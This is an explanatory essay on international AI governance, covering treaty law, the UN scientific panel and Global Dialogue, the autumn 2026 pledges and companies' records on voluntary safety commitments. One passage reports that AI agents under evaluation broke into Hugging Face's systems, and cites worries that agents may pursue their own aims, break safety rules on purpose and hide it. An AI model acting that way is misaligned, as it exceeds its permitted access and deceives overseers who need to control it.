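# Binding AI treaties and advisory recommendations: enforceability and the case for a convention with a secretariat

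## What makes an international commitment binding, and what a secretariat is

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) take two legal forms. A treaty, or convention, is a written agreement between states, or between states and international organisations, that creates duties under international law. An advisory instrument, which lawyers often call soft law, is a declaration, recommendation, set of principles or pledge that creates no legal duty to comply. Most international agreements on AI are advisory, and the main exception is the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention. The advisory text with the widest reach is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, issued in 2021 by UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. It applies to all 194 UNESCO member states, according to *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), a briefing from the British research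 programme K4DD.

In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister asked the UN to explore a framework convention on AI safeguards. Such a convention is appealing because states would have to keep their commitments and somebody would check that they did. International law obliges the parties to a treaty to comply once it is in force, but it provides no checking and very little penalty for breach, so negotiators have to write these into the treaty.

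### When a text is a treaty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in 1980, sets out the basic rules. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". An accord, a protocol or even a declaration can therefore be a treaty if the states intended to bind themselves legally.

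Whether a document is a treaty depends heavily on whether the states intended to be bound by it, as a dispute between Gabon and Equatorial Guinea shows. Gabon relied on a document that, by its account, the two countries' presidents had signed at Bata in 1974. The document was titled "Convention", contained clauses on borders and on sovereignty over islands, and had been on the UN's treaty register since 2004. In *Land and Maritime Delimitation and Sovereignty over Islands (Gabon/Equatorial Guinea)* (2025), the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, nevertheless decided by fourteen votes to one that it was not a treaty. The judges considered the wording, the circumstances of the drafting and the later conduct of both states. The wording was ambiguous, since some clauses ceded territory and others appeared to make this depend on future agreements. Evidence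 about the drafting was thin and contradictory. The states' conduct was decisive, because neither ever carried the document out, and they negotiated over the same questions between 1979 and 2003 without invoking it.

Drafters can avoid this kind of argument by stating their intention. The governments behind the Helsinki Final Act, the 1975 East–West accord on security and human rights, showed that they did not intend it to be binding by specifying that the text could not go on the UN's register. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes a working presumption that significant agreements between states are binding unless the parties indicate otherwise. After the Bata ruling, relying on that presumption would be unwise. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that helps to codify international law, is working on clearer guidance. It has received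 Forteau's *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* (2025), and in June 2026 Fife (2026) presented five draft conclusions from its drafting committee. According to the law research centre ICLRC, the aim is to help states distinguish binding from non-binding agreements, not to make non-binding agreements binding.

Once a treaty is in force, Article 26 of the Vienna Convention obliges the parties to perform it in good faith, a rule known as *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"). Under Article 27, a party cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to perform the treaty. A government would therefore still be in breach if its parliament refused to pass the AI law that a treaty called for.

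Not every sentence in a treaty creates a duty. Bodansky (2016) explains in *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* that the verb usually determines whether a sentence does. "Shall" generally marks an obligation and "should" a recommendation, while verbs such as "recognize" only record what the parties think. The last issue that negotiators settled in Paris in 2015 was a "shall" that had slipped into a clause on developed countries' emission targets where they had intended "should". They corrected it before adopting the text.

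### From negotiation to entry into force

Negotiation ends with adoption, which fixes the content of the text but does not by itself give any state a substantive duty. At a diplomatic conference, adoption requires the votes of two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. Within an international organisation, a resolution is usually enough. The UN General Assembly adopted a convention on negotiable cargo documents this way on 15 December 2025. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection, the convention was to open for signature in Ghana in the second half of 2026.

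The next step is signature, which for most large treaties is subject to ratification, so the signing state has not yet agreed to be bound. But Article 18 does require it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join. If a state signed a convention against a dangerous type of AI training and then rushed through such a project before ratifying, other signatories would have grounds to object.

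Ratification is the act by which a state that has signed a treaty agrees to be bound by it. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, the time between signing and ratifying allows governments to win approval at home and pass the laws they will need. A state that never signed can often join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. Each state sends its formal document of ratification or accession to a depositary, often the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the records and notifies the other states.

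A treaty enters into force on the terms it sets, commonly after a fixed number of ratifications. A state that has ratified a treaty in force is a party to it. Negotiators can also require that particular kinds of state take part. The Paris Agreement, for example, needed ratification by at least 55 states accounting for at least 55% of global greenhouse gas emissions. An AI convention could require ratification by the states that host most of the world's AI computing power. This would prevent the treaty from taking effect only among states with little of that computing power, but it would also let a few states delay its entry into force.

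All this takes time. States adopted the agreement on biodiversity in the high seas in June 2023, and it met its conditions for entry into force on 19 September 2025. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024) contrasts how slowly new international law is made with the pace of the technology. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties can reduce the delay by letting states agree to apply a treaty, or part of it, provisionally before it enters into force.

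### Narrowing a commitment, or leaving it

A state can join a treaty without accepting all of it by making a reservation, a statement made when signing or joining that excludes or changes the legal effect of certain provisions for that state. A state might, for instance, accept an AI convention except as it applies to military models. Article 19 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows reservations unless the treaty prohibits them or they are incompatible with its object and purpose. Other states can object, but the treaty still operates between the objecting and reserving states unless the objector clearly says otherwise. Under most treaties, a state that does not object within twelve months is treated as having accepted the reservation. The other parties owe the reserving state no more on the reserved point than it owes them.

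A declaration attached to a ratification is weaker. It records how a state understands a provision and does not purport to change its effect. (The same word also serves as a title for whole instruments, most of the AI declarations among them.)

Withdrawal depends first on the treaty's own terms. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then with at least twelve months' notice. Arms control treaties usually make withdrawal easier. As Abbott and colleagues note, most of them copy a clause from the 1963 test ban treaty that lets a party leave if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests".

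A state could instead argue that AI had changed too much for the treaty to still bind it. Under Article 62, a fundamental change of circumstances counts only if the parties did not foresee it, it removes an essential basis of their consent, and it radically transforms their remaining obligations. Everyone who negotiates on AI expects rapid change, so this argument would be hard to win.

### Four properties that people confuse

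"Binding" often serves as shorthand for "effective" or "enforceable". Bodansky shows that even eminent international lawyers made this slip over the Paris Agreement, one of them calling it a statement of good intentions because it lacked sanctions. It is a treaty all the same. Four properties need separate treatment:

- Legal force: whether the commitment creates a duty under international law.
- Precision: how exactly it defines the conduct it calls for.
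- Verification: whether anyone gathers and judges evidence on what the parties actually do.
- Enforcement: whether breaking the commitment brings a cost that others impose.

Each can be present without the others, as four existing instruments illustrate.

| Instrument | Legal force | Precision | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (1985) | Yes | Low; mostly general language | No independent inspectors | No independent body to impose penalties |
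| Basel standards on bank capital | No | High | Members review one another's rules | National supervisors act against banks |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Yes | High | International inspectors | Parties can suspend a violator's rights or take the case to the UN |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | No | Low | Readiness assessments, made jointly with the state | None |

The committee of bank supervisors that writes the Basel standards says its conclusions have no legal force. *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (Raustiala, 2005) cites that disclaimer while arguing that states choose legal form, depth of commitment and monitoring separately. The 1963 test ban treaty, by contrast, is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to any outside body.

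Scholars disagree on whether legal force comes in degrees. Abbott and colleagues place it on a scale from unconditional duties down to explicit denials of any duty. Raustiala treats it as either present or absent, and only an agreement's other features as matters of degree. His approach is more useful for someone drafting a convention, because the instrument either is a treaty or is not, and a vague clause in a treaty is better described as a weak duty than as a partly legal one.

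### How duties reach companies, and who enforces them

Companies develop most advanced AI, but treaties ordinarily bind states. Columbia University's *A “Legally Binding” Climate Agreement* (2010) explains that international commitments take effect through the laws, policies and regulations that each state adopts.

Suppose a convention required every party to make developers report training runs that use a large amount of compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). A state would ratify the convention, its legislature would pass a reporting law, and its regulator would fine a developer that hid a run. The developer would have broken national law, not the treaty. If the legislature never passed the law, the developer would typically have broken no rule, and only the state would be in breach of the treaty. Courts in some countries can apply certain treaty provisions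 directly, but a duty to set up a reporting system needs legislation almost everywhere.

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it without that state's consent. So a developer could avoid the rules by working from a country that had not joined, unless the parties used their own laws to control access to their markets, chips or data centres.

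No world police force enforces international commitments, because states have never created a government above themselves. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, as Gabon and Equatorial Guinea did for theirs in a special agreement signed in 2016. The UN Security Council can order sanctions when it finds a threat to peace, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto them.

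The remaining remedies are mostly self-help. A state that breaks a treaty owes reparation to the states it injures. If it refuses, Abbott and colleagues explain, they may respond with proportionate measures such as withdrawing trade concessions or suspending aid. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a serious ("material") breach can also entitle other parties to suspend or end the treaty. This remedy is awkward for a safety treaty, because if one state trains a forbidden model, allowing the others to do the same makes matters worse.

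### The bodies a convention creates

A framework convention is a treaty that sets general duties and institutions and leaves detailed rules to later agreements, such as protocols. A protocol is a treaty attached to the convention that adds specific duties for the states that accept it. The ozone convention of 1985 had few firm commitments, and two years later the Montreal Protocol added precise limits on the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. This method lets states start before they agree on details. Its weakness is that a state can join the convention and decline every protocol.

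The conference of the parties is the regular meeting at which the parties review the treaty and take decisions under it. It is usually not a legislature. Bodansky notes that most decisions of the conference under the UN's 1992 climate convention do not bind states. A decision has legal force only where the treaty grants it, for example where parties must count their emissions using methods "agreed by" the conference. In an AI treaty, a similar clause would let the conference update thresholds and tests, which date quickly, without a new ratification each time.

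A secretariat is the permanent staff that serves a treaty. At a minimum, it arranges meetings, circulates documents and collects reports. The climate secretariat also keeps a public registry of national climate plans, and the secretariat of the organisation that runs the Chemical Weapons Convention employs inspectors and sends them into chemical plants. A call for "a convention with a secretariat" therefore leaves open whether anyone will check compliance. Designers cannot simply copy an inspectorate from another field. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination cautions that the models from aviation, shipping and nuclear energy cover specific subject areas, whereas AI systems are decentralised.

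Anyone who designs an AI convention therefore has five matters to settle:

1. Should the commitments be legally binding at all, and if so, which of them?
2. What must each state do, and require of its companies, in terms precise enough that an outsider could tell whether it had done so?
3. What may the secretariat do without asking permission, and who pays for it?
4. Who decides that a party has broken its duties, and what follows?
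5. Which states must join before the treaty starts, and what would bring them in and keep them there?

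## What advisory bodies and voluntary pledges on AI have achieved

Critics call advisory work on AI toothless. They say that experts write reports and leaders sign declarations, but companies carry on as they would have anyway. Carme Artigas, Spain's former minister for digitalization, was one such critic while co-chairing the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 people that the UN Secretary-General convened in 2023. According to TIME, she told a summit in Dubai in February 2024, "Whatever we do must be binding, otherwise it makes no sense."

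The record since then only partly supports her. The UN's advisers have worked faster than treaty negotiators usually do, and lawmakers have copied advisory texts into law. Companies can show that they kept about half of one early set of promises. But four leading developers have weakened the promise that would burden them most, to pause if their models came close to a danger threshold.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

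*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 final report of the UN's AI Advisory Body, examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. It found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none of them and seven countries took part in all of them. The count leaves out UNESCO's near-universal Recommendation, so it measures exclusion from smaller initiatives, not from AI diplomacy as a whole.

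To fill the gap, the members proposed a scientific panel that would publish an annual report, quarterly digests and extra reports on new risks. They also proposed a twice-yearly policy dialogue, where states could tell one another about serious AI incidents, and an AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the panel and the dialogue.

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (26 August 2025) set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The panel publishes one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so members may describe a risk but may not tell governments what to do about it. They can also publish thematic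 briefs when they see a need.

The Dialogue brings governments, companies and civil society together once a year for at most two days. Both bodies are limited to non-military AI. The Secretary-General has to support them "within existing resources", and the resolution creates no AI office. The resolution's list of topics for the Dialogue does not include incidents.

Neither body can demand documents from a company, test a model without the developer's consent, or require a government to respond to its findings. The panel's job is to assess existing research, so it has little to assess when a developer publishes nothing about a model.

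The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but less than six months later states split over the appointment of the panel's members. On 12 February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, including China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to a Russian member. According to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel an overreach and said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate".

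The panel has no binding powers, but this did not gain it the support of the United States, home to most of the leading AI developers. That weakens the argument that states should settle for advice because the United States will accept it.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. The report covers seven domains, from the science of AI to its effects on security, economies and human rights. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The members also warn that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio says in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

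The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI then showed that it could respond to a particular event. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 21 September, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the panel's thematic brief on the breach, which was released unedited as world leaders gathered in New York. The panel's members concluded that the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. They were more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that pursue their own aims, break safety rules on purpose and hide what they do. They also suggested that the safety of AI may now bear on the collective security of states, and not only on how companies are run.

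The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. The founding resolution requires only a summary by the two co-chairs, so the meeting was not going to produce an agreement between states. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, have the larger task of consulting governments on "common understandings" about priorities. The Assembly can then decide in its 2027–28 session whether the two bodies should continue. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure their creation, told Stokel-Walker that only this review could give them "more teeth".

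Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) called the new bodies "mostly powerless" before either had met. It cited a shortage of money, rivalry between the United States and China, and the lack of any means of enforcement. It also noted that the UN office serving them will apparently rely on voluntary contributions, some from technology firms. That would leave the panel's support staff partly dependent on companies whose products the panel assesses.

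The panel has no enforcement powers, but its members produced two assessments within about seven months of their appointment. There is little sign so far that the assessments have changed what any government does.

### What the newest pledges commit anyone to

Leaders and companies issued three AI pledges within seven weeks in autumn 2026. The office of the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September. Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of capability at the time. On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) was signed on 9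 November, and the Government of the Netherlands published it the next day.

| | Call for Control | White House Accord | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed | Leaders or ministers of 20 countries, and the president of the European Commission | President Trump; Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Nine governments; nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI |
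| Content | Requests to companies, governments and UN members | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an external auditor, board oversight | Common evaluation methods, disclosure, shutdown mechanisms, incident reporting |
| Deadlines | None | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None |
| Who checks | Nobody | Auditors whom the companies hire, and committees of their own boards | National authorities and independent evaluators |
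| What follows a breach | Nothing | Nothing; the pledge is voluntary | Nothing stated |

The Call is much weaker than the demand for binding oversight that some press reports described. The leaders ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution", which could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. A government could honour this request by attending talks and then deciding against any institution. The word "mandatory" appears once, where the leaders ask companies to include mandatory testing before release in their own safety protocols. The signatories commit themselves to little, since most of the text concerns what companies and UN members should do. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

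The institution the leaders describe would still do more than any existing UN body on AI. Enabling verification calls for a secretariat with technical staff, and convening states when a model crosses a threshold requires someone to decide that it has done so.

The Paris signatories went further by making commitments, though even these have no legal force. Developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to install mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Governments commit to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers. All signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format.

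Other passages offer much less. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices, so a developer could argue that its present arrangements are enough. On sharing information about serious incidents, the signatories only recognise the value of better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They also commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which adds nothing in countries without such standards.

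Leaders from Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both the Call and the Declaration. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed neither. The Declaration lists earlier work it builds on, including the Call and a Security Council meeting in September, but not the UN panel or the Global Dialogue. This is modest evidence that the panel has not yet become the common reference point for governments.

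The White House Accord is a domestic arrangement between the US government and six companies, but it matters abroad because those companies include several of the leading developers. It has four layers. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks that the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator checks them independently, and a committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that managers fix the problems. Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026) also summed up the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

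The original text had no dates, but the companies agreed on some in early December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The wording on the board committee is softer. Each company "will aim" to have the committee meet by 31 January and review its compliance, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

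These dates make the Accord the easiest of the three pledges to check, since anyone can see whether a company has an auditor on 1 January. Meeting the dates would show much less about safety. The companies choose the auditors, who will start a month before the minimum standards are due, and the standards are the companies' own. An auditor can therefore confirm that a company followed its rules without finding that the rules were adequate. The Accord's text includes the possibility that governments may eventually turn the measures into law, but it sets no date for that either.

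No Chinese government body or company signed any of the three new pledges. Chinese firms are sometimes willing to sign voluntary pledges, as three did at the AI summit in Seoul in 2024. How companies treated the Seoul pledge and an earlier one to the White House is a better guide to how they will treat the new pledges than the wording of those pledges.

### How companies have kept earlier promises

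In July 2023 the Biden administration began securing eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, and sixteen companies had signed by July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tested how well the companies kept these commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company scored one point on an indicator if its published documents showed that it had done what the wording called for, and zero otherwise. This gave 480 judgements, based on evidence up to the end of 2024.

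The sixteen companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. They averaged 17% on that commitment, and eleven scored zero.

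Wang and colleagues counted only what companies disclosed, so these figures do not mean that companies broke 47% of their promises. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to disclose anything, and a firm with excellent security may have good reason to keep the details secret. Some signatories also scarcely develop models, so a duty to guard unreleased weights fits them badly. The study does establish that the public could not tell whether companies had kept about half of what they promised. The White House had created no mechanism to monitor the commitments.

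A high score does not show that the pledge changed what a company did. OpenAI might have tested its models for dangerous capabilities without being asked. Wang and colleagues did not compare the signatories with similar companies that had signed nothing, and they say future reporting should clarify what companies would have done anyway.

Twenty companies made stronger written promises in Seoul in May 2024, when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They undertook to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below them. They also undertook to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would do this. Publishing a document is about the easiest and most visible duty a company could accept, but according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight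 of the twenty had published no framework by late 2025, some eighteen months after signing. The eight included all three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, Zhipu.ai and 01.ai.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve published company frameworks against 65 weighted criteria on how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. The criteria draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, three times the median score. Companies could therefore make up much of the shortfall by doing what rivals already do, without solving new scientific problems. Stelling and colleagues also found many commitments too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do or to determine afterwards whether it had kept its word.

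A company may not follow its safety framework, even if the framework is precise. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for having outside reviewers check whether companies do, and notes that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commission such reviews. These two commitments are a start, but the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer for such reviews.

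The most recent scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, used public documents and a survey to gather evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each weighting the indicators as they saw fit. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, scoring 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

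The reviewers graded companies against their own idea of good practice, not against the companies' promises, so a low grade does not prove a breach, and a different panel might have marked more generously. The Future of Life Institute's finding about pledges to pause depends much less on the reviewers' judgment. The institute reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had pledged to pause on their own if their models neared red lines, and have since weakened or dropped those pledges. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

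Those pledges closely resemble the undertaking in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks a company cannot control, and they matter most in an emergency. A company that pauses alone bears all the losses while its rivals catch up. Making the pledge conditional on rivals is sensible for each company, but if they all do so, none has promised to stop first. A rule covering every developer could remove this reason for backing out if each developer believed the others would obey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded from the Index that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put a durable alternative in place.

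### What advice does well

The best argument for advisory work is its speed. The UN panel issued its first report just over ten months after the resolution that created it, and it assessed the Hugging Face breach in the same season the breach happened. The agreement on high-seas biodiversity took more than two years after adoption to meet the conditions for its entry into force. The comparison is somewhat unfair to treaties, because a report has no legal force. Still, a convention that relied only on its own negotiators would have had nothing to offer in September 2026, and any AI treaty will probably need a body that can work as fast as the panel.

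Broad membership is another strength. Delegations from 163 countries went to Geneva, while 118 countries had belonged to none of the seven initiatives that the UN's advisers examined. States that build no frontier models could hear the same evidence as those that do. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, suggested to Stokel-Walker that the UN should concentrate on problems that cross borders, such as monitoring AI incidents, so that each country does not have to build its own system.

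Shared evidence has value only if governments trust it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues that scientific panels must give governments assessments that fit political reality while keeping scientists free from political pressure. Panels that lose this balance, he writes, lose their authority and wither. The American vote against the UN panel's members and the panel's possible reliance on company money both put that balance at risk.

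Public scoring can also draw out evidence that companies would otherwise keep to themselves. When the Future of Life Institute released its previous index, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five leading companies had answered the institute's survey for the first time. They had no legal duty to reply.

Advisory texts can end up as law. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defined an AI system in a non-binding recommendation in 2019. The U.S. Code (*15 U.S.C. § 9401*) defines AI in almost the same words, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "a given set of human-defined objectives". *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the definition from the OECD through the European Union's AI Act to the UN panel's report.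 Negotiators often spend a long time on what a treaty covers, and here they could start from wording already familiar in the US, the EU and the UN.

Salvaggio argues that successive revisions of the OECD's definition of AI have pushed out the people who design AI systems, which makes it harder to hold them responsible. If he is right, lawmakers who copy advisory wording copy its faults along with its merits. A definition by itself also costs companies nothing. The OECD's success shows that advisers can supply lawmakers with language, but it doesn't show whether they can persuade anyone to give up a profitable model.

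The Seoul frameworks may be the more important case, because they concern conduct. According to Stelling and colleagues, new legislation increasingly builds companies' safety frameworks into reporting requirements, which lets regulators ask about documents that began as voluntary promises. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. The timing suggests that the coming laws improved the voluntary frameworks, although the companies may have had other reasons to revise them.

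### Telling useful advice from idle advice

The record suggests six signs that an advisory body or a pledge is worth a government's time:

- An outsider could tell if someone had failed. The Accord's deadline for hiring auditors meets this test, and the Call's request to "explore" an institution does not.
- Signatories must publish evidence of what they did. Wang and colleagues suggest a report six months after signing, covering each commitment in turn. The Paris signatories agreed to publish evaluation results, but set no date.
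- Somebody other than the signatory chooses the checker and the standard. Under the Accord, companies hire the auditor and set the rules that the auditor applies.
- The promise survives when it becomes expensive. The simplest way to find out is to compare each new version of a company's framework with the last one, especially the passages on when it would stop.
- An official body has to consider the advice by a known date. The UN panel's next report goes to the Dialogue in May 2027, and the Assembly reviews both bodies soon afterwards. If governments ignore the report at both meetings, the charge of toothlessness will be much harder to answer.
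- The people who could act on the advice are taking part. Nighat Dad, who has advised the UN on AI, told Stokel-Walker that only a few AI companies, and the governments of the countries where they are based, can apply the brakes. The United States voted against the panel's members, and no Chinese company or official signed any of the autumn's three pledges.

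## Deciding whether legal force would change behaviour

When four leading developers weakened or dropped their pledges to pause near a danger threshold, nobody had legal grounds to object. Under a treaty, the governments of the countries where they work could have had a duty to other states to require the pause by law. But it is far from certain that those governments would have passed the law and applied it when it became expensive. Political scientists and international lawyers have argued for over thirty years about whether treaties in general change what states do, or whether states sign only what they would have done anyway.

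### What a treaty adds to a promise

The usual argument for a treaty is that a promise is more credible if breaking it would hurt the state that made it. Guzman explains in *The Design of International Agreements* that states can make a breach more harmful to the state that commits it by choosing treaty form, providing for dispute settlement and arranging monitoring. These features improve compliance, but states often leave them out because they also increase the parties' combined loss if a state breaks the agreement anyway.

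*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) illustrates the difference legal force can make with the treaty that restricted American and Soviet defences against ballistic missiles. Without the treaty, the Soviet Union could lawfully have built a missile defence system, and the United States would have responded with its own system or some other limited move. Building the same system in violation of the treaty would have provoked a hostile reaction across the whole relationship. This is a judgement about a hypothetical case, but it suggests that legal form can lead other governments to treat the same act as a betrayal.

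Ratification can also build support at home. Ministries have to agree on a position, legislators have to vote, and officials have to work out what the state must do. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, an article on the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, says this process creates legitimacy that helps governments put the rules into effect. It also says the convention was of paramount importance to Uruguay's case when the country defended its tobacco controls against a company before a tribunal. A government that ordered an AI developer to hand over test results could expect a similar challenge, and a treaty duty would strengthen its defence.

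A treaty also outlasts the government that ratified it, at least formally. A new president can ignore a predecessor's pledge but has to give notice to leave a treaty. This protection is modest, since the United States has left the Paris Agreement on climate change twice.

### What states give up to get one

Treaty negotiations take years and may fail. The tobacco article notes that states bear the burdens of negotiation early, while any benefits come much later. More than ten years of talks on the law of the sea produced a convention that a new American administration then rejected. Legislatures can also refuse to ratify what their diplomats agreed to. *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms* cites the American failure to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change as a prominent example, and notes that ratification rates vary widely between agreements and within them.

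K4DD says non-binding AI agreements are popular partly because they have no built-in consequences for states that ignore them, which makes states more willing to join. Companies and civil society groups can also take part directly. But if states join because they can ignore the agreement without consequences, a long list of members is weak evidence that any of them will change its behaviour.

Legal form can also weaken an agreement's content. Raustiala observes that some agreements require deep changes in policy, while others merely ratify what states already do. According to Chayes and Chayes, one source of weaker agreements is that governments consider during negotiations whether they and the others could comply, and may settle for a looser, more general text if they doubt it. Chayes and Chayes think such a text can still be the start of serious work on a problem.

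A fair comparison is between the treaty states would actually sign and the pledge they would actually make. Comparing binding and non-binding versions of the same text makes the treaty look better than it is, because negotiators would not accept the same wording in both. A government might pledge to halt training above a named risk level, but agree in a treaty only to take "appropriate measures".

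States also use treaties and advisory texts against each other, as Shaffer and Pollack show in *Hard v. Soft Law*, though most writers treat the two as alternatives or complements. In AI, a government that disliked a convention could sponsor milder guidelines elsewhere, and its companies could then claim to follow international standards while ignoring the treaty.

Advice does not necessarily work better than binding law. In 2010 the World Health Organization adopted a voluntary code to discourage rich countries from recruiting health workers from countries that were short of them. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* reports that, four years later, most informants in four high-income countries said their countries had made no significant change in policy or regulation as a direct result of the code. Informants in an earlier study had said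 much the same eleven months after adoption. The evidence is informed opinion from a few countries, but it suggests that the code's wide acceptance, which supporters of advisory texts value, was not enough to change policy significantly.

### The case that states mostly mean to comply

Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can measure how often states comply with international law. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to turn that record into a compliance rate. The claim that states generally keep their treaties and the rival claim that they do so only when it suits them are therefore both working assumptions. Chayes and Chayes prefer the first because it is more useful to people who want to improve compliance, and they offer three kinds of reason to think it plausible.

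Governments comply with treaties partly for bureaucratic reasons. They don't have time to keep reassessing whether each commitment is worthwhile, so officials follow the established rule unless something important changes. An official who wants to break a treaty outright has to persuade the rest of the government.

States may also comply with treaties because the treaties reflect their interests. No state has to sign, and each can try to protect what it cares about during negotiations. Negotiation can also change how a state sees its interests. Before the talks on the 1985 ozone convention, the US State Department had to clear its position with the departments of Commerce and Energy, the space agency, the environmental regulator and several White House offices. People who negotiate a text this way often have to carry it out later, which gives them a reason to make it workable.

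Finally, governments feel some obligation to obey the law. Chayes and Chayes argue that the strongest evidence for this is the trouble states take over treaty wording. Diplomats would be unlikely to fight for years over clauses they expected everyone to ignore.

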